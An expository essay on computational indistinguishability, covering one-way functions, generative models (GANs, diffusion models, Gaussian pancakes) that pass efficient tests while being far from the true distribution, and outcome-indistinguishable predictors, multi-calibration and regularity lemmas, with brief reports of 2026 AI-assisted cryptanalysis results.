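Whether one-way functions exist was still an open question at the start of December 2026, and *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) calls their existence a long-standing conjecture. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle it, because that would exclude only Algorithmica. The proof would show that some instances of some problems are hard, but a one-way function has to be hard to invert on almost all of its random inputs.

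In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm is subexponential but, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains, still not polynomial. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% because of proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP.

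The refutation limits how hard some one-way functions can be to invert. If a circuit with a number of gates proportional to n computes f, then inverting f amounts to solving a 3-SAT problem whose number of variables is also proportional to n. The new algorithm does this in subexponential time. Such an f can still be one-way, since subexponential time may exceed every polynomial, but it would need longer inputs to reach the same security.

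### When one scheme fails

One-way functions exist if even one function is one-way, so refuting the assumption would require breaking every candidate. Levin reduced this to a single task by constructing a universal function, whose input consists of a program and a string x. The function runs the program on x for |x|² steps and outputs the program together with its result. If any one-way function exists, some fixed program computes a quadratic-time version of it. A random input contains that program with a small but constant probability, so the universal function is hard to invert on at least that share of inputs. This makes it a *weak* one-way function, which is enough because, as *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) notes, weak one-way functions exist if and only if ordinary ones do. No known attack comes close to inverting the universal function on nearly all inputs.

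AI systems have found attacks on particular schemes, including HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one non-specialist researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a hidden symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses. This reduced the expected work to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, and doubling the key size would restore the original security. It does not affect other lattice schemes, so it is very weak evidence against one-way functions in general. It is stronger evidence that a scheme can survive two years of expert review and still have a serious weakness. *some notes about anthropics new results* (Green, 2026)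 adds that this kind of attack is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

Other results affect only asymptotic security. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind two current standards. It beats earlier methods only at key sizes far beyond those in use, and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits. Still, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes the company as having less long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which both standards rely, and more in unstructured ones. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reported that outside cryptographers called the computing resources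 required "galactic" but expected the attack to improve soon.

Designers can guard against a flaw in one candidate generator by combining two. They run both with independent seeds and add the outputs bit by bit, without carrying. The resulting string passes every efficient test as long as either generator is good. If an efficient test could distinguish the combined string from random bits, an evaluator could also use it to detect the good generator's output, by generating the other string and adding it before running the test.

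A model that has already passed can also fail later, when someone finds a new attack. LEA is a 24-round cipher that remains unbroken, but researchers also study versions with fewer rounds. Suppose Nature is 13-round LEA with a secret key, and the model answers each new query with fresh random bits. By Anthropic's account, the best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of chosen inputs, so an evaluator in early 2026 had no practical way to expose the model. Mythos Preview then found an attack that recovers a 13-round key from fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted inputs, about a billion, in under an hour on a desktop computer. With the key, an evaluator can predict Nature's answers to further queries, and the model fails almost at once.

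Some deployed cryptography is now in a similar position. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name any algorithms or describe any methods, and they said that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. They also said that the weaknesses "have always existed". If such a weakness yields a fast test, that test already existed during the years when the scheme passed every published test. An evaluator who relies on a cryptographic assumption therefore has to allow for undiscovered tests, which someone could later run on data the evaluator has already released.

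## Neural-network generators and continuous data

A pseudorandom generator outputs bits, while an image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into colour values. Running Nature's sampling program on pseudorandom coins also gives an incorrect model of images, but that program could be much more complicated than any network a developer would train. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, showed that a shallow network is enough to produce such a model. Arora and colleagues' generator is larger than the discriminators it passes, but the newer generator can pass discriminators that are larger and deeper than it is.

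### What the theorem compares

Both networks are ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with 0. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than Lr. Besides the earlier definition by moving probability, Wasserstein distance has an equivalent one in terms of scores:

W(P, Q) = largest value of (average of f under P − average of f under Q), over all 1-Lipschitz f

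The formula has to limit the steepness of f, because otherwise multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the gap by 10. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function but may need exponentially many units, and nobody can train a discriminator that large.

The theorem assumes that *local* pseudorandom generators exist, in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits, however long the seed is. It applies to any "diverse" target distribution that a constant-depth, polynomial-size ReLU network can produce from uniform random numbers, so a correct generator exists. For any such target, there is a second network, also of constant depth and polynomial size, whose output distribution is at least a constant Wasserstein distance from the target. Yet no ReLU discriminator of polynomial depth, size and Lipschitz constant gives the two distributions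 noticeably different average scores.

A target is *(N, β)-diverse* if every distribution on at most N points is at Wasserstein distance at least β from it. The theorem requires this for a constant β and N = 2ᵐ, where m is the length of the seed. For example, the uniform distribution on a 200-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is (2³⁴⁶, ½)-diverse. A ball of radius 1 has a volume of at most (18/200)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵, so 2³⁴⁶ such balls cover less than half of the cube. Wherever a generator with a 346-bit seed places its outputs, more than half of the cube is over a distance of 1 from all of them, so the Wasserstein distance is more than ½. A distance of ½ is modest, since two random points in the cube are typically 5.8 apart, but diversity requires very little of the target. Chen and colleagues also prove that many networks with random weights produce diverse distributions.

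### Building the generator

The first step maps bits to bits, using a local generator that stretches m bits to d. Each output bit depends on k seed bits, so a ReLU network whose size depends only on k can compute it. A non-local generator would be less suitable, because a network that simulates a deep circuit can have a Lipschitz constant exponential in the depth, far above the limit for the discriminators.

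Suppose a discriminator gave generated and random strings noticeably different average scores. Then for some cut-off t, the test "is the score above t?" would distinguish them with noticeable advantage. A polynomial-size circuit can compute this test, which contradicts the assumption about the local generator. The two distributions are still far apart, because the generator has only 2ᵐ seeds.

**From bits to continuous data.** The second step divides the bits into blocks and reads each block as a binary fraction, so that 101 becomes ½ + ⅛ = 0.625. A network can compute this weighted sum in one layer. With n random bits per block, the result is within 2⁻ⁿ of a uniform number between 0 and 1 in Wasserstein distance. The generator then feeds these numbers into the network that produces the target from uniform numbers. As with pseudorandom coins in Nature's sampling program, a discriminator that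 could tell the final output from the target could also be used to tell the original bits from random ones. The generator still has at most 2ᵐ possible outputs, so its distribution remains far from the diverse target.

**From random bits to Gaussian seeds.** In practice a GAN's seed usually consists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The last step turns each number x into a bit with two ReLU units:

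h(x) = ReLU(x/ξ + 1) − ReLU(x/ξ − 1) − 1

This function equals −1 below −ξ and 1 above ξ, with a straight line in between. For 100 seed numbers and ξ = 0.0001, the chance that any of them falls between −ξ and ξ is at most 0.8%. Reducing ξ makes the error smaller but the generator steeper. If the generator's Lipschitz constant must be polynomial, the gap in average scores can be smaller than any chosen inverse polynomial, though this construction does not make it negligible.

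The usual candidate for the local generator is Goldreich's, which picks k seed positions at random for each output bit and applies the same fixed function to the bits there. Several broad families of attack provably fail against it, including those based on linear algebra and statistical queries. Given the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a subexponential algorithm can recover the seed, but the theorem requires only that polynomial-time attacks fail.

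### A discriminator that failed, and a test that works

Chen and colleagues also tested the construction experimentally, using Goldreich's generator with 50 seed bits and 200 output bits. Each output bit is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + (x₄ AND x₅), added without carrying, where the five x's are seed bits at randomly chosen positions. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, to separate the output from random strings. A discriminator that always answers "50% likely to be real" has a loss of 0 on their scale, and a useful one would have a negative loss. All four discriminators' losses on test data stayed above 0 throughout training.

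The distributions are far apart. Counting the strings near each possible output shows that 99.8% of all 200-bit strings differ from every output in more than 40 bits. When the bits are written as ±1, the Wasserstein distance is therefore above 12, while two random strings are typically 20 apart.

A test much simpler than a search through all 2⁵⁰ seeds can detect this. The evaluator, who knows which seed positions feed each output bit, tries all 1,024 values of ten seed bits. For about 73 of the 200 output bits, x₄ or x₅ is among the guessed bits, so the AND becomes a constant or a single unknown bit. This leaves about 73 linear equations in the other 40 seed bits. For a generated string, the correct guess always gives solvable equations. For a random string, each guess gives solvable equations with probability at most 2⁻³³, so the probability that any of the 1,024 guesses does is at most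 2⁻²³. The test's advantage is at least 1 − 2⁻²³, and it runs in well under a second.

The failure of the four discriminators shows only that this training method did not find a good test. A very good test did exist, so the failure is weak evidence that none exists. The attack is consistent with the theorem, which is about what happens as the seed grows. With a 10,000-bit seed and a correspondingly longer output (about 260,000 bits), the evaluator would have to guess about 190 bits, which is infeasible.

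### Why a certificate is hard to obtain

A proof that all discriminators of a certain size fail would be much stronger evidence than any number of examples of discriminators that fail. But Chen and colleagues' second theorem shows that proving this without an unproved assumption would be a breakthrough in complexity theory, even for modest discriminators.

Suppose a generator turns m uniform numbers, its seed, into d numbers, where d is at least a constant times m log m, and someone proves that no discriminator of constant depth and slightly more than linear size has an advantage above ε. After converting the numbers to bits, let h(x) be 1 if some seed produces x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a circuit receives a string that is random half of the time and generated the other half. If the circuit computes h correctly with probability ½ + a, then it is a test with an advantage of about 2a, because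 h is 1 on every generated string and almost never 1 on a random one. The proof would therefore show that small circuits cannot compute h much better than by guessing, even though h is easy to describe and anyone with a seed that produces x can quickly verify that h(x) = 1.

The circuits here consist of *threshold gates*, which output 1 when a weighted sum exceeds a bound. A pair of ReLU units can imitate such a gate. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth D needs at least n^(1 + cθ^(−D)) wires to decide whether the number of ones in n bits is odd, for constants c > 0 and θ > 1. The exponent rapidly approaches 1 as D grows. Proving that a generator passes discriminators of size d^(1 + exp(−D^0.99)), where the exponent approaches 1 slightly more slowly, would show that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. This means that circuits of logarithmic depth with ordinary gates can compute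 something that no polynomial-size threshold circuit of constant depth can.

Even depth-two circuits have been difficult to analyse. According to *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026), the best earlier bounds were about a decade old and applied only below a quadratic number of gates. AI has also produced a new lower bound for general circuits. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers found the bound inside an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, and that checking a list of n items for duplicates takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive a, which is more than linear but less than n^1.01 for large n. Neither result gives a developer the certificate, so for now a guarantee of passing all these discriminators has to rest on an assumption, as the first theorem does.

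### Gaussian data with a hidden direction

In the first example, the incorrect generator is elaborate and the target can be ordinary. The model can also be very simple, with the hidden structure in Nature instead. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) studies data that follow a bell curve in every direction except one, where they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". The model is an ordinary n-dimensional bell curve.

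Let w be a secret direction, chosen at random, and let ⟨y, w⟩ be the coordinate of a point y along it. Nature's density at y is proportional to

exp(−π|y|²) × Σₖ exp(−π(k − γ⟨y, w⟩)²/β²)

where k runs over all the integers. The first factor is the model's density. The second is large only when γ⟨y, w⟩ is close to an integer, so the layers are about 1/γ apart and about β/γ thick.

With n = 400, γ = 40 and β = 0.01, nearly all the data lie in about 80 layers, spaced 0.025 apart. Someone who knows w can compute γ⟨y, w⟩ and check whether it is within 0.01 of an integer. About 99% of real points and 2% of the model's pass this check, so the advantage is about 0.97 on a single draw.

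Someone who doesn't know w would naturally compute averages such as the mean, the variance in each direction and the correlations between coordinates. In directions at right angles to w, these match a Gaussian's exactly. Along w, the layers are closely and evenly spaced, so averaging a smooth function over them gives almost the same answer as averaging it over the whole Gaussian curve. For the variance, the difference is approximately 2γ² exp(−πγ²). With γ = 40 this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹⁸⁰, too small for any feasible number of draws to reveal. For the same reason, the other low moments, which are averages of low powers of the coordinates, are too close to a Gaussian's to tell apart.

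Fewer layers would be easier to detect, because measuring the variance in every direction exposes them in time roughly exp(γ²). Bruna and colleagues therefore prove hardness only for γ ≥ 2√n. They show that an efficient test in this range would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating worst-case lattice problems to within polynomial factors. One of these problems, GapSVP, is to decide whether a lattice's shortest non-zero vector is below a given length or longer by more than a given factor. The result assumes only that no efficient quantum algorithm solves such problems on every lattice, which could be true even if most lattices were easy.

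*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) derives the same kind of hardness from *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of solving random linear equations modulo a number when each equation contains a small error. The hardness then holds for far fewer layers, with γ as small as n^δ for any fixed δ > 0.

Bruna and colleagues also prove, without any assumption, that when γ is on the order of √n, an algorithm that can only obtain averages over the data needs exponentially many of them, even if each is exponentially precise. Such *statistical query* algorithms include many common learning methods, but not all efficient algorithms. One that falls outside this class finds w in polynomial time if the layers have no thickness. It combines points with whole-number coefficients so that they nearly cancel, leaving a very short vector y. Then γ⟨y, w⟩ is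 an integer smaller than 1 in absolute value, so it is 0 and y is perpendicular to w. Enough such vectors determine w. The coefficients are so large that a little thickness in the layers ruins the calculation. The lattice assumption matters because the proof about averages alone would not rule out a method of this kind.

A small neural network can also produce data with a hidden direction. *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (Chen, Li and Li, 2022) constructs ReLU networks with d outputs, one hidden layer, and on the order of log d / log log d units per output. The data they generate is far from a d-dimensional Gaussian but matches its low-order moments, and no statistical query algorithm can tell the two apart in polynomial time. This result does not rule out other kinds of efficient algorithms.

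### What a diffusion model would have to learn

Diffusion models, which underlie many image generators, learn to remove noise from data and then generate new data by starting from pure noise. To do this, they need the *score* at each noise level, which is the direction in which the logarithm of the density rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Earlier work proved that accurate scores are enough to sample efficiently from almost any distribution. Song (2024), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, proved that learning the scores can be infeasible.

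The proof uses the learned scores to test for layers. At a point z, the model's bell curve has the score −2πz. At each noise level, the evaluator draws points from the bell curve and averages the squared difference between this value and the learned score. If the data follow the bell curve, accurate learned scores give a small difference. If the data have layers, the difference must be at least a constant divided by log d at some noise level. If it were smaller at every level, the sampler would produce something close to the bell curve, although accurate scores should make it reproduce the layers. So an efficient way to learn the scores to within about 1/√(log d) would reveal the hidden direction and break the lattice assumption.

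An ordinary residual network can represent the scores, so the difficulty lies entirely in learning them. Polynomially many samples also contain enough information to find w, but the known method searches through all directions. A developer who only wants to pass efficient tests on samples doesn't need the scores, because plain Gaussian noise is enough.

*DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025) extends the result to mixtures of Gaussians. If LWE is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the scores of every mixture of about d^ε Gaussians to within 1/√(d log d). Gaussian mixtures are a standard model in statistics, but the hard cases are still essentially layers along a secret direction.

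### Are these examples contrived?

One objection is that nobody would encounter such a distribution by accident. In their paper on GANs, Chen and colleagues concede that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce their generator, and suggest that training may steer networks away from such cases. Song similarly calls for assumptions about data that rule out the layers but still allow realistic distributions.

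The objection is strong against anyone who wants to predict what training will do. It does less to defend the claim that passing efficient tests *proves* a model is close to Nature, because one counterexample refutes that claim. To save the claim, an evaluator must identify what is special about the data or the training, and nobody has yet found a condition that is both realistic and sufficient in general. Some ordinary data also contain encrypted messages. A model that replaces these with random bytes is wrong about them, but no one without the keys can tell.

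*Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions* (Montanari and Vu, 2025) gives a partial reply without cryptography. The data are n × n matrices uuᵀ, where u has k non-zero entries, each equal to 1/√k or −1/√k. Anyone can sample such a matrix by choosing u at random. But a diffusion model has to recover the matrix from noise. At some noise levels this is possible in principle, but no known efficient method does better than estimating the matrix as approximately zero. Generation starts at high noise, where the model makes this estimate and so adds no matrix to the noise. When the noise is low enough for the model to detect a matrix, the sample doesn't contain one, so the output stays near zero.

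An experiment tested this with n = 350 and k = 20, using data that were zero half of the time and a matrix of this kind the other half. A graph neural network removed noise better than the standard spectral method, but nearly all the matrices it generated were close to zero. The Wasserstein distance between the generated and real data was at least 0.48, close to the 0.50 predicted for large n. The prediction relies on a conjecture about the noise levels at which efficient methods fail. A developer who knew the structure of the matrices could avoid the problem by generating u first.

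So a model can do almost as well on its training objective as any efficient method and still be badly wrong, even when the data are simple. But this model doesn't pass every efficient test. Half of the real matrices have size 1 and almost none of the generated ones do, so a test that measures size has an advantage of nearly ½.

Another response is to accept the examples and change the goal. Chen and colleagues suggest that closeness in Wasserstein distance may be too much to ask, since a generator that passes every polynomial-time test would serve equally well in any polynomial-time application. This is true of applications designed without the secret w. But someone who later learned w could tell whether a new point was genuine by checking it against the layers in real data, which the model's data lack.

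## Predictors whose outcomes cannot be told from real ones

A predictor's success can be defined as passing tests rather than as closeness to Nature. Dwork and colleagues call a predictor p *outcome indistinguishable* for a test family, with tolerance ε, if no test in the family has an advantage above ε in distinguishing real records from records whose outcomes are drawn from p's probabilities. The definition doesn't limit how far p(i) can be from Nature's probability p*(i), so an incorrect model can satisfy it.

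Dwork and colleagues prove, without unproved assumptions, that such a predictor exists for every Nature and every family of tests up to a given size. Like the memoriser, it passes a family of tests chosen in advance and may need more computation than the tests do. Memorising a sample would not be enough, because a predictor must also give probabilities for people outside the sample. The generated records describe people newly drawn from the real population, so a test cannot detect the predictor by counting duplicates.

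### Accuracy and calibration in subgroups

A test family can check a predictor's average in any subgroup S. The test for S outputs 1 if the person belongs to S and the outcome is 1. If S makes up a share w of the population, the test's advantage is

w × | average of p* in S − average of p in S |

Suppose that 30% of patients carry a certain gene and 90% of the carriers survive, but a model gives every patient a survival probability of ½. A test that outputs 1 when the patient is a carrier who survived will do so on 27% of real records and 15% of generated ones, so its advantage is 0.12.

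If a predictor passes this test, its average prediction in S is within ε/w of the true average. *Multi-accuracy*, a requirement from research on algorithmic fairness, demands accurate averages in many subgroups at once. Dwork and colleagues show that it is closely related to passing tests that receive only people and outcomes. Any such test that uses no randomness defines two subgroups: the people for whom it outputs 1 when the outcome is 1, and those for whom it outputs 1 when the outcome is 0. The test's advantage is at most the sum of the predictor's errors in those two averages. So a predictor with accurate averages in every subgroup that a small program can recognise passes every small test of this kind.

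Overall accuracy can hide large errors in a subgroup. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe a lender for whom 10% of applicants belong to a minority, and 40% of that minority would repay a loan. A classifier that rejects the whole minority and classifies 99% of everyone else correctly has an overall error of 4.9%, but it misclassifies 40% of the minority. A test that checks whether a record shows a minority applicant who repays has an advantage of 0.04, because 4% of real records do and no generated ones do.

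A model with accurate averages can still make another kind of error. In the secret-key example with the roles swapped, Nature tosses a fair coin for each person and the model predicts F(k, x), which is always 0 or 1. Without the key, no efficient test that receives only people and outcomes can distinguish generated outcomes from real ones. But the model predicts every outcome with certainty and is wrong half of the time. A test that also receives the prediction can check whether it equals the outcome. The two always match in generated records and match half of the time in real ones, so the test's advantage is ½.

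Tests that receive the prediction can enforce *multi-calibration*, which means that in each subgroup, a share of about v of the people who receive prediction v have outcome 1. The test for a subgroup S and a value v outputs 1 if the person is in S, the prediction is v and the outcome is 1. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing such tests implies multi-calibration and vice versa, for suitable subgroups and tolerances. But small groups require a very strict tolerance ε. For predictions rounded to m values and subgroups that each make up at least a share γ of the population, ε = α²γ/m is enough for calibration to within α. With ten values, subgroups of at least 10% and α = 0.1, ε is 0.0001. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover predictions that fewer than 1% of a subgroup receive.

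In the original secret-key example, calibration checks do not reveal that the model is wrong. The model predicts ½ for everyone, and in every large subgroup that an efficient program can recognise without the key, about half of the people have outcome 1. Since the prediction never varies, giving it to a test adds no information.

### Building the predictor

The construction starts by predicting ½ for everyone and then repeats three steps:

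1. Look for a test A whose advantage is above ε, and stop if there is none. Let Δ be the rate at which A outputs 1 on real records minus its rate on generated ones.
2. For each person i, let δ(i) = A(i, 1) − A(i, 0). This is 1 if A outputs 1 only for outcome 1, −1 if it does so only for outcome 0, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference.
3. Add Δ·δ(i) to p(i), and replace any result below 0 by 0 and any above 1 by 1.

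(Dwork and colleagues move half as far in each round, but the full step gives a slightly better bound.)

Replacing p(i) by p*(i) would change the chance that A outputs 1 on person i by (p*(i) − p(i))·δ(i). Averaging this over the population gives

Δ = average of (p* − p)·δ

So δ is correlated with the predictor's error, and moving along it reduces that error. Let D be the mean squared distance to the truth, the average of (p* − p)². After the step, and before any replacement by 0 or 1, it becomes

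average of (p* − p − Δδ)² = D − 2Δ² + Δ² × (average of δ²) ≤ D − Δ²

The inequality holds because δ² is never more than 1. Clipping values to the range from 0 to 1 can only bring them closer to p*, which lies in that range. Since |Δ| is greater than ε, each round lowers D by more than ε².

D is always between 0 and 1, so there are at most 1/ε² rounds from any starting point. Starting from ½ makes D at most ¼ and reduces the limit to 1/(4ε²), or 100 rounds for ε = 0.05. The tolerance of 0.0001 in the calibration example raises the limit to 25 million rounds. The same argument covers tests that can query the predictor or read its code, although the predictor may then have to be much larger.

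In the gene example, suppose half of the non-carriers survive, so the model is right about them. D starts at 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.048. The first round raises every carrier's prediction by 0.12, to 0.62, which reduces D to 0.024. Two more rounds raise the prediction to 0.704 and then 0.763. The test's advantage is now 0.041, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the process stops, although the carriers' true survival rate is 0.9.

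The proof shows that a good predictor exists, but to build one, a developer has to find a successful test in each round. A family of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ tests is too large to try one by one. Dwork and colleagues note that a general shortcut is unlikely, because the search is as hard as *agnostic learning*, which means finding nearly the best rule in a class when no rule in it fits the data perfectly. For some simple classes of rules, efficient learning algorithms do exist, and developers can use them to find the tests.

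The number of records needed is more manageable and, as with the memoriser, depends on the logarithm of the number of tests N. Using fresh records for every round takes on the order of log N/ε⁴ records in total, or about a billion for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ tests and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and smaller terms. Hu and colleagues replace log N with the fat-shattering dimension, a measure of the family's richness that can be finite even for an infinite family.

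### Why the process can stop far from the truth

In the secret-key example, every true probability is 0 or 1, so D is ¼ when the predictor gives everyone ½. No test without the key has an advantage above ε, so the process stops before its first round, with D still at ¼. The proof limits the number of rounds but does not show that D reaches 0, because a round takes place only if a test in the family detects an error.

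We now add to the family the program that has the key k written in and checks whether the outcome equals F(k, x). This program has Δ = ½. For each person, δ is 1 if F(k, x) = 1 and −1 otherwise. The first round therefore raises the prediction to 1 for everyone whose outcome is 1 and lowers it to 0 for everyone else, which reduces D from ¼ to 0.

If Nature tossed a fair coin for each person, the process without the key would also stop before its first round, but this time its predictor would be perfect. An evaluator who watched both runs would see no test succeed in either, and so could not tell from the passed tests whether the remaining error is 0 or ¼.

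### The regularity lemma

Each round adds two copies of the successful test to the predictor, along with a little arithmetic. If the tests are circuits of at most s gates, each round adds about 3s gates, so the final predictor has on the order of s/ε² gates. For ε = 0.05, it is at most about 300 times the size of the largest test. The bound doesn't depend on Nature's complexity, so it would hold even if Nature's outcomes came from a random table with 2¹²⁸ entries.

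This result has a forerunner in complexity theory. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009), considered an arbitrary function g with values between 0 and 1, and a family of test functions f with values in the same range. They proved that some function h, which combines on the order of 1/ε² members of the family, satisfies

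| average of f(x)·(g(x) − h(x)) | ≤ ε for every f in the family

For a predictor, g is p* and h is p. The proof uses the same argument about falling squared distance.

The result is called a *regularity lemma*, after Szemerédi's lemma in graph theory, which shows, roughly, that any large, dense network splits into a small number of parts between which the links look random. In a friendship network, let x be a pair of people and let g(x) be 1 if they are friends. Each test function picks out the pairs with one person in a group S and the other in a group T. The function h then gives every pair a probability of friendship, and these probabilities predict the number of friendships between any two separate groups to within a small fraction of the number of all pairs. They may still be poor predictors of whether two particular people are friends.

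Trevisan and colleagues stress that h need not agree with g on many inputs. It may be too high on some and too low on others, as long as no test in the family can distinguish the two groups. In the secret-key example, a prediction of ½ is too low for half of the people and too high for the rest.

They also show that if g takes only the values 0 and 1, no function in the family has an average error much below half of h's. So if an outcome-indistinguishable predictor is very wrong about a deterministic Nature, every predictor simple enough to belong to the family is also quite wrong. A more complex predictor might still be accurate.

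**Tests larger than the predictor.** In this construction the predictor is larger than the tests. Trevisan and colleagues prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. For any size s, they choose Nature at random from a family of hash functions slightly too complex for predictors of size s. With high probability, every predictor of that size then does little better than guessing. A somewhat larger test can compute Nature's function and compare the result with the outcome, which distinguishes real outcomes from the predictor's with an advantage of at least 0.45.

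This argument fixes the size first and then chooses a Nature to defeat it. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, reverse the order. For any given deterministic Nature, they prove that some predictor passes every test up to, say, the hundredth power of its own size. The proof starts with a small predictor and looks for a test within that limit that it fails. If there is one, adding it to the predictor makes the predictor much larger but lowers D by about ε². This can happen only a limited number of times, so one of the predictors must pass. With people described by n bits and ε = 0.1, its size is somewhere between n and n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰. Most circuits in that range are too large to build, but the theorem shows that a wrong predictor can pass tests much larger than itself.

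### Beyond yes-or-no outcomes

Trevisan and colleagues also use the lemma to build generators. Suppose Nature produces n-bit strings, each with probability at most 2ᵏ/2ⁿ. Multiplying each probability by 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ gives a function g with values between 0 and 1, and the lemma gives a simpler function h with the same average. The generator picks a random string x, keeps it with probability h(x) and otherwise tries again. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average.

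The generator passes the chosen family of tests, as the memoriser does, but it spreads its output much more widely. For 256-bit strings and k = 10, it needs about 1,000 attempts per string, and no string has a probability above 2⁻²⁴⁶, so duplicates almost never occur. However, h must be larger, because it has to meet a tolerance of ε/2ᵏ instead of ε.

The generator's distribution can still be far from Nature's. Suppose F now takes 256-bit inputs, k is again a secret key, and Nature is uniform over the 256-bit strings x for which F(k, x) = 1. Setting h to ½ everywhere makes the generator uniform over all 256-bit strings. No efficient test without the key can tell the two distributions apart, but the total variation distance between them is about ½, because only about half of all strings satisfy F(k, x) = 1.

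Dwork and Tankala use similar ideas to interpret an advantage that is neither negligible nor close to 1. They show that for any Nature and model, and for some limit on the tests' size, there is a stand-in that no test within the limit can tell from the model with an advantage above ε. The stand-in's total variation distance from Nature is within ε of the best advantage that such a test has in telling Nature from the model. So if the best advantage is 0.1, these tests can barely tell the model from a distribution that really is about 0.1 away from Nature, even though the model's own distance from Nature could be close to 1.

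Later work extends the definition of outcome indistinguishability. *Beyond Bernoulli* (2022), by the five researchers who introduced the original definition, covers outcomes from large discrete or continuous sets, such as a patient's blood pressure. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (2023), by Hu, Livni Navon and Reingold, deals with a single object too large to write down, such as an enormous network, which a test can examine only by querying individual parts.

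### Demanding the right probabilities

A stricter requirement compares probabilities instead of outcomes. Each test receives a person, the real outcome and a probability from either Nature or the predictor. Dwork and colleagues call a predictor *prediction indistinguishable* if no test in the family can distinguish its probabilities from Nature's.

One simple test makes this almost the same as requiring the predictor to be close to Nature's probabilities. Given an outcome and a probability, the test outputs 0 with probability |outcome − probability| and 1 otherwise. Suppose Nature's probabilities are all 0 or 1. The test then always outputs 1 when given Nature's probabilities. When given the predictor's, it outputs 0 at a rate equal to the average of |p* − p|, so its advantage is the predictor's mean absolute error. A predictor that passes with tolerance ε must therefore be within ε of Nature's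 probabilities on average. If Nature's probabilities differ from 0 or 1 by τ on average, the bound becomes 4τ + ε.

In the secret-key example, this test has an advantage of ½, although it needs no key and performs only a subtraction and a random choice. It succeeds because it receives Nature's probabilities, which no evaluator has. An evaluator with only the predictions and the real outcomes would find that |outcome − prediction| is ½ for every person, which is also what they would find if Nature tossed fair coins and the predictions were correct.

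The stricter requirement adds much less if each test in the family, when given Nature's own probabilities, has about the same chance of outputting 1 whatever Nature is. Calibration tests have this property because outcomes drawn from the stated probabilities are very likely to match them. For such tests, Dwork and colleagues prove that indistinguishable predictions and indistinguishable outcomes are equivalent, up to a factor of 3 in ε.

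### Whether the error matters for decisions

Someone who uses a predictor to make decisions may not need the true probabilities. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows that passing the right tests guarantees good decisions compared with a chosen class of alternatives.

A *loss* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the outcome and the action taken, and a *decision rule* chooses an action for each person. A test can compute the rule's loss on a record and output 1 with that probability, so its overall chance of outputting 1 is the expected loss. If the family includes this test, the rule's expected loss on real outcomes is within ε of its expected loss on modelled ones.

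This leads to a guarantee about acting on the predictions. The *best response* to p(i) is the action with the lowest expected loss if the outcome is 1 with probability p(i). Compare it with any other rule c, assuming that the family includes the loss tests for both:

- On modelled outcomes, the best response does at least as well as c, because p(i) is the true probability there.
- Switching to real outcomes raises the expected loss of the best response by at most ε and lowers that of c by at most ε.
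- On real outcomes, the best response therefore does at most 2ε worse than c.

The guarantee can cover many losses at once, so people who weigh errors differently can all use the same predictor, called an *omnipredictor*.

Gopalan and colleagues also work out which properties are needed. Ordinary calibration is enough for the best response. For a rule c, the difference in expected loss between real and modelled outcomes is the average of

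(p*(i) − p(i)) × (loss of c(i) if the outcome is 1 − loss of c(i) if it is 0)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for Δ, so multi-accuracy for the second factor is enough. With the losses used in linear and logistic regression, that factor is −c(i), so the predictor only has to be calibrated and multi-accurate for the rules themselves.

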